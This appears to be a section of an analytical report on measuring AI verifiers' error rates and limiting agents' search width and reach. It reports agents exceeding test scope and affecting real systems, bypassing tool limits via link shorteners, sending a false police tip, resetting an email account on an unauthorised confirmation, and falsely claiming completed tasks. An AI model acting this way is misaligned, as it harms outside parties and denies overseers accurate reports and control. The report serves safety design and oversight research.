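A model becomes harder to check as it improves, even when it isn't exploiting its grader. Iyengar found this with fixed programming tests, and Luo and colleagues found it with agents that test their own work. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that found the same for model verifiers in mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. The verifier's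 f therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83, although nobody had changed it or trained a model against it.

In a separate exploratory study, Zhang asked two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that had passed the weak tests. The table gives the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct program above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

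| Judge | Programs by small models | Its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Each judge did about as badly on the other's programs as on its own, so the problem seems to be that the programs are harder to judge, not that judges are lenient towards their own work. The two columns use different sets of programs, so they do not isolate the effect of the writer's ability.

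### When to measure the verifier again

Training changes the mistakes a model makes, so an f measured before training can't be relied on afterwards. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both of a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is a sensible minimum for a published experiment, but too few measurements for an operator who relies on the verifier during training, because f can change quickly. In the arithmetic experiment, it rose from a low value to nearly 1 within the first tenth of the run.

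The verifier's reliability changes at very different rates during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when a model was trained on its own majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Under a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%, but a strong judge showed no such trend. No fixed number of steps between measurements suits every case. The operator needs to measure again at least for every version of the model that will work behind the gate, and more often during training if the reward rises faster than accuracy on a trusted check.

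An operator who measures f repeatedly needs more wrong candidates per measurement to be confident in all the results together. If the verifier rejects all 59 wrong candidates in a single measurement, the operator can be 95% confident that f is at most 0.05. For 95% confidence in ten such measurements together, each has to reach 99.5%, which takes 104 wrong candidates, all of them rejected. The ten measurements therefore need 1,040 wrong candidates, each produced by the current version of the model and labelled by something more reliable than the verifier.

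Measuring f is still necessary when a trusted verifier is used for some of the training. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on one step in ten, training mostly recovered from the errors that had stopped it early, though preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Training succeeded, but in most cases f for the faulty verifier still rose to 1, meaning it could no longer reject any of the model's mistakes. This happened because the model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

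A sound proof checker is an exception because it never accepts an invalid proof, so its f stays at zero whatever the model has learned. However, the statements it checks proofs against can be wrong, and training can make an agent better at finding unintended proofs of them. The agent can then exploit a larger share of the wrong statements, although the risk of this happening on a given statement can never exceed the share of all statements that are wrong.

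## Turning error rates into a limit on freedom

An operator who has measured a verifier's error rates still has to decide what the agent may do. The argument for letting severity settle this has four premises:

1. An operator should use an agent's result only if it has passed a severe test.
2. Searching more widely can make a test less severe.
3. Someone can calculate or measure how much severity a search loses.
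4. An agent can do harm only through the results that the operator accepts.

The conclusion is that an agent may search as widely as the severity of its verifier allows, and that it needs no other limit. The premises about tests support only an upper limit on the search. The claim that no other limit is needed also depends on the premise about harm, which is the weakest of the four.

### Which results need a severe test

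The demand for a severe test is too broad. If an agent suggests a bad title for a slide, its user loses a few seconds. Google DeepMind's framework for handing tasks to agents, set out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lets short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip its safeguards, because checking them may take more effort than they are worth. But when an error would be very harmful, no imperfect test is good enough. The demand is defensible if the severity required rises with the harm an error would do. Severity does not measure that harm, so the operator has to estimate it separately.

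The premise about wider search is true only when the tests used to select a result are also the evidence for it. Widening the search does no harm if the result is then checked with a new test, or if the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate.

### How many trials a search requires

A verifier's false acceptance rate, f, is hard to measure in practice because it may be above zero even if the verifier rejects every wrong program in a test. Suppose a tester plants errors in 300 correct programs and the verifier rejects all 300. If f were 1%, it would do this about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the tester can be 95% confident that f is at most about 1%. Under the rule that an agent may make about α/f tries, where α is the accepted risk per search, a 5% risk allows five candidates.

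| Trials, all rejected | 95% upper bound on f | Candidates allowed at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 51 |
| about 58,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| about 584,000 | 0.0005% | 10,000 |

The ratio between the first and last columns is nearly constant. For n trials and N candidates, the two conditions are (1 − f)^n = 0.05 and (1 − f)^N = 0.95. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

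n / N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The tester therefore needs about 58 candidates known to be wrong for every candidate the agent may submit, however good the verifier is. One false acceptance in the 300 trials would cut the agent's limit from five candidates to three.

A critic could object that this applies a 5% margin twice, once to the measurement and once to the search. A Bayesian who starts with every value of f equally probable needs only 19 clean trials per candidate searched. An operator might instead ask for at most a 5% chance that the verifier passes its trials and then accepts a wrong candidate in the search. That takes about seven trials per candidate, but a search of 10,000 candidates would still need about 69,000 trials.

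Testers can get wrong candidates with less work than planting errors takes by giving the agent tasks they know have no solution. Every acceptance is then false, so nobody has to label anything. They can also run the whole search each time, so that the measurement includes the effect of whatever the agent learns from the verdicts. If 59 such searches, each of 10,000 candidates, produce no acceptances, testers can be 95% confident that the risk per search is at most 5%. This takes 590,000 candidates, almost the same number as before. At one second per check, checking them would take one computer about a week, so computing time alone does not rule out measuring a wide search.

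### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The bigger obstacle is that all these calculations treat the trial errors as a random sample of the agent's own mistakes, and the two can differ greatly. For one set of software faults, the tests rejected every fix from which *Veritas* had deleted a line but accepted 14% of the patches that Rajan's model wrote to fool them.

Suppose 1% of an agent's wrong candidates contain a kind of mistake that nobody planted and the verifier always misses. Then f is at least 1%, even after 584,000 clean trials. An operator who relied on those trials and allowed 10,000 candidates, when the right limit was five, would be practically certain to accept a wrong one if the agent could not solve the task.

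For 10,000 candidates to be safe, such unforeseen mistakes must make up less than about one in 195,000 of the agent's wrong candidates. Planting more errors cannot show that they are this rare, because testers plant only errors they have thought of. Giving the agent unsolvable tasks helps, because the agent then makes its own mistakes, but these may differ from its near misses on solvable tasks. A new version of the agent may also make different mistakes.

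Sampling can therefore support a search of perhaps a few dozen candidates. In a search of thousands, trust in the verifier has to be based on how it works. Lean's kernel meets this requirement for proofs because it checks every step against fixed rules.

Drawing hidden test inputs at random also provides a structural reason, though not a proof, because the random draw limits how often a faulty program passes. If 10,000 programs are each wrong on at least 1% of inputs, there is less than a 5% chance that any of them passes a test of 1,215 inputs, provided the agent sees only passes and failures and stops at the first acceptance. This supports only the weaker claim that an accepted program is right on more than 99% of inputs, so a program that fails only on lists of more than a thousand numbers could easily pass.

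Safety engineers face the same limit on what testing can show. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Confidence that an aircraft meets the target therefore has to come largely from its design.

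### Harm during the search

Even a perfect verifier would not make the premise about harm true. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard test of hacking skill, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Checking the answer is trivial because it only has to match the hidden data. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 such a challenge, with internet access deliberately switched on and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

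Ordinary work would presumably produce a much lower rate than a hacking test without safeguards. But harm of this kind accumulates with the number of runs just as false acceptances do. If each run has a probability h of a harmful action, the risk over N runs is

1 − (1 − h)^N

With h at 9/43, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of doing harm at least once. The formula does not include the verifier's error rate, so improving the verifier does not lower the risk.

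Agents also take unintended actions in less hostile settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description.

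Checking the finished work would not have prevented these actions. The link-shortening case also shows that a limit inside an agent's own tools may fail. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by removing live web access from its internal evaluations.

Asking a person to approve drastic actions works only if the right person answers. In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and unrestricted access to their own machines. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account and asked for confirmation. Someone who was not its owner confirmed, and Ash lost access to its mail. In several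 other cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

### A separate limit on reach

An operator can make the premise about harm nearly true by sealing the agent's environment. The agent's reach, meaning the actions with outside effects it may take, then needs a separate limit, based on whether an action's effects extend beyond that environment and whether anyone can reverse them.

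| | Inside a sealed environment | On outside people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Testing a sorting program on a copy of a shop's database: no limit | Flagging an entry in the live database: allow a limited number, and keep a record |
| Irreversible | Overwriting the only copy of the test results: make a backup first | Deleting live records or emailing customers: a person with authority approves each action |

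Tomašev and colleagues also treat reversibility as decisive. Their framework lets the system automatically reassign a reversible task that fails, but requires it to stop or call a person if the failed task is important and irreversible. Stopping then limits further damage but doesn't undo the first mistake, so approval has to come before the action. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. A shop can correct a wrong price, but may already have sold goods at that price.

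The sandbox's isolation needs to be tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An operator who trusted the design of those evaluations would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not reach any real systems.

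It is hard to be sure that a search has found every such incident. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It then discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. This was a much more severe test than the first, because it could have exposed incidents in transcripts that nobody had checked. However, finding all four known cases is weak evidence of the scan's sensitivity. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

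Measuring h does not solve the problem for wide searches. At a 5% risk, an operator would need about 58 harmless trial runs for each run with real access, the same ratio as for the verifier, and any harmful trial would do real damage. Isolation is therefore what lets an agent run thousands of times without doing outside harm, just as the kernel's rules make thousands of proof attempts safe to check.

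Operators can add a second barrier in case the first fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier verifies actions and has its own false acceptance rate, so it can back up isolation but not replace it.

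Complete isolation also rules out some useful work that needs the web, such as comparing current prices or reading new research. Saved copies of pages are safer than a live connection, but they go out of date. Restricting the agent to reading does not remove the risk, since some of the incidents in Anthropic's October report involved only obtaining data.

### How existing rules compare

*Intelligent AI Delegation* nearly ties an agent's freedom to verification. Under its rule of "contract-first decomposition", an operator delegates a task only if someone can precisely verify the outcome. If the task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system splits it until each part can be verified by an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

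This rule classifies checks by kind and sets no error rate. Formal proofs and unit tests both qualify, although formal proofs may support millions of attempts and unit tests only a few. Splitting a task also creates more opportunities for a wrong acceptance. If each of 50 parts has an independent 1% risk, the risk of at least one wrong acceptance is 39%. Even if every part is right, the parts may not fit together, so the whole needs its own check.

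Tomašev and colleagues give agents with a good reputation more authority and less supervision, but note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. In Mayo's terms, success on easy tasks does not severely test the claim that the agent is reliable on hard ones. A reputation based on results is also weak evidence of an agent's reach unless someone has recorded what the agent did along the way.

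Their permission rules are more useful for limiting what an agent can reach. Agents get standing permissions for routine work, but in fields such as healthcare each permission lasts only for the immediate task and may require a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of a task to another may pass on only the access that part needs. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation or a suspicious action cancels the permissions of every agent in the chain.

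The US Food and Drug Administration has a rule for medical software that resembles the proposal more closely. It can authorise a device along with a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application if they meet the criteria in the plan. This fixes the specification and the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, as the gate in *Statistical Gödel Machines* does. But authorising a range of changes does not by itself limit how many attempts the manufacturer makes, so bounding the total risk would also require an error budget.

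Ranking agents by autonomy is different from using error rates to limit their freedom. Shapira and colleagues use a scale by Reuth Mirsky that runs from L0, no autonomy, to L5, full autonomy. They place their agents at L2, where an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

Such a level describes what an agent can do, whereas a limit on freedom concerns what its operator lets it do. Ash was an L2 agent with administrator access, and that combination made the email reset possible. The level also doesn't account for the verifier. An L2 agent that submits proofs to Lean can safely make far more attempts than an L4 agent whose work goes to an unreliable judge. Reach would be less of a problem with an L3 agent, because it would stop and ask more often. But its ability to recognize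 when to ask would need testing, since the agents in Luo and colleagues' study detected only 61% of their own wrong solutions.

### The case for expected loss

A rival view is that freedom should depend on expected loss, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Rabanser and colleagues score the safety of agents this way, multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average harm of those violations. They call this average harm "severity", which is unrelated to Mayo's use of the word.

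The two views can lead to very different recommendations. In the table, the verifier has f = 0.01 and accepts every correct candidate, and the loss from a wrong result is expressed as a multiple of the value of a correct one.

| Task | Base rate p | Cost of a wrong result | Severity limit at a 5% risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with cheap errors | 0.5 | 1 | 5 tries | No limit |
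| Hard, with costly errors | 0.001 | 1,000 | 5 tries | Do not start |

The severity limit is the same for both tasks because it doesn't depend on the base rate or the harm a wrong result does. Anyone who knew both would be right to use expected loss instead. On the easy task, 99% of accepted results are right, so stopping after five tries would mean losing good results. On the hard task, only 9% are right, and each wrong result does a thousand times as much harm as a right one does good.

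The advantage disappears when nobody knows the base rate, p. If a wrong result does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even p for this verifier is about 3.8%. On a new kind of problem, an operator may be unable to tell a p of 1% from one of 10%. Using expected loss to set the limit would then lead to either prohibition or complete freedom, depending on the operator's guess.

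Estimates of harm can be just as rough. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that does minor harm in 4% of tasks scores the same as one that does grave harm in 1%. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint, which is closer to a limit than a trade-off.

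The two views can be combined by letting the stakes set the tolerated risk, α. If a wrong acceptance costs L and the operator will tolerate an expected loss of B per search, α is B/L and the limit becomes

N ≤ B / (L × f)

Suppose the operator will tolerate an expected loss of $1,000 and f is 0.0001. The agent gets 100 tries if a wrong acceptance costs $100,000, and 10 if it costs $1 million. The operator has to estimate that cost but, as with the α/f rule, not the base rate p. The formula therefore suits new problems better than routine work, where the operator can estimate p and should use it.

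### Open-ended work

Another objection is that severity limits would exclude some of the most valuable work an agent could do. Nobody has a verifier with a known f for a new interpretation of a historical event, a research programme or a product design. If f could be anything up to 1, a strict rule allows no tries. Splitting such work into checkable parts may discard the idea that made it valuable. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that open-ended research needs either highly trusted agents or expensive supervision.

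The objection defeats a rule that treats every output as something to rely on. Neither Popper nor Mayo restricts conjecture, and an operator can likewise let the agent search without limit in a sealed environment and label its results as conjectures. The label should state that the result has not passed a severe test, how many candidates the agent considered, and how it chose this one.

The limit on width then applies only to the conjectures that reach a real test, however many the agent considered. Suppose an agent compares 100,000 designs for a catalyst and a chemist makes the best five. If the laboratory test has an f of 0.01, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of the five is just under 5%. But that f has to be accurate for designs that survived the agent's selection. If the agent's simulation and the laboratory test both miss the same kind of flaw, bad designs among the five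 are more likely than other bad designs to have it and pass the test.

This arrangement depends on people respecting the label. The label is easily lost when someone copies a result into a report, and the agent may not give an honest count of its attempts, as the write-ups in the Epoch AI study showed. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks, and a thousand plausible conjectures a day could have the same effect. The operator should therefore keep the count outside the agent's control and cap the number of conjectures it hands over. A label also doesn't help when trying out an idea is itself harmful, so an agent that is free to propose untested drugs should not be able to order one for a patient.
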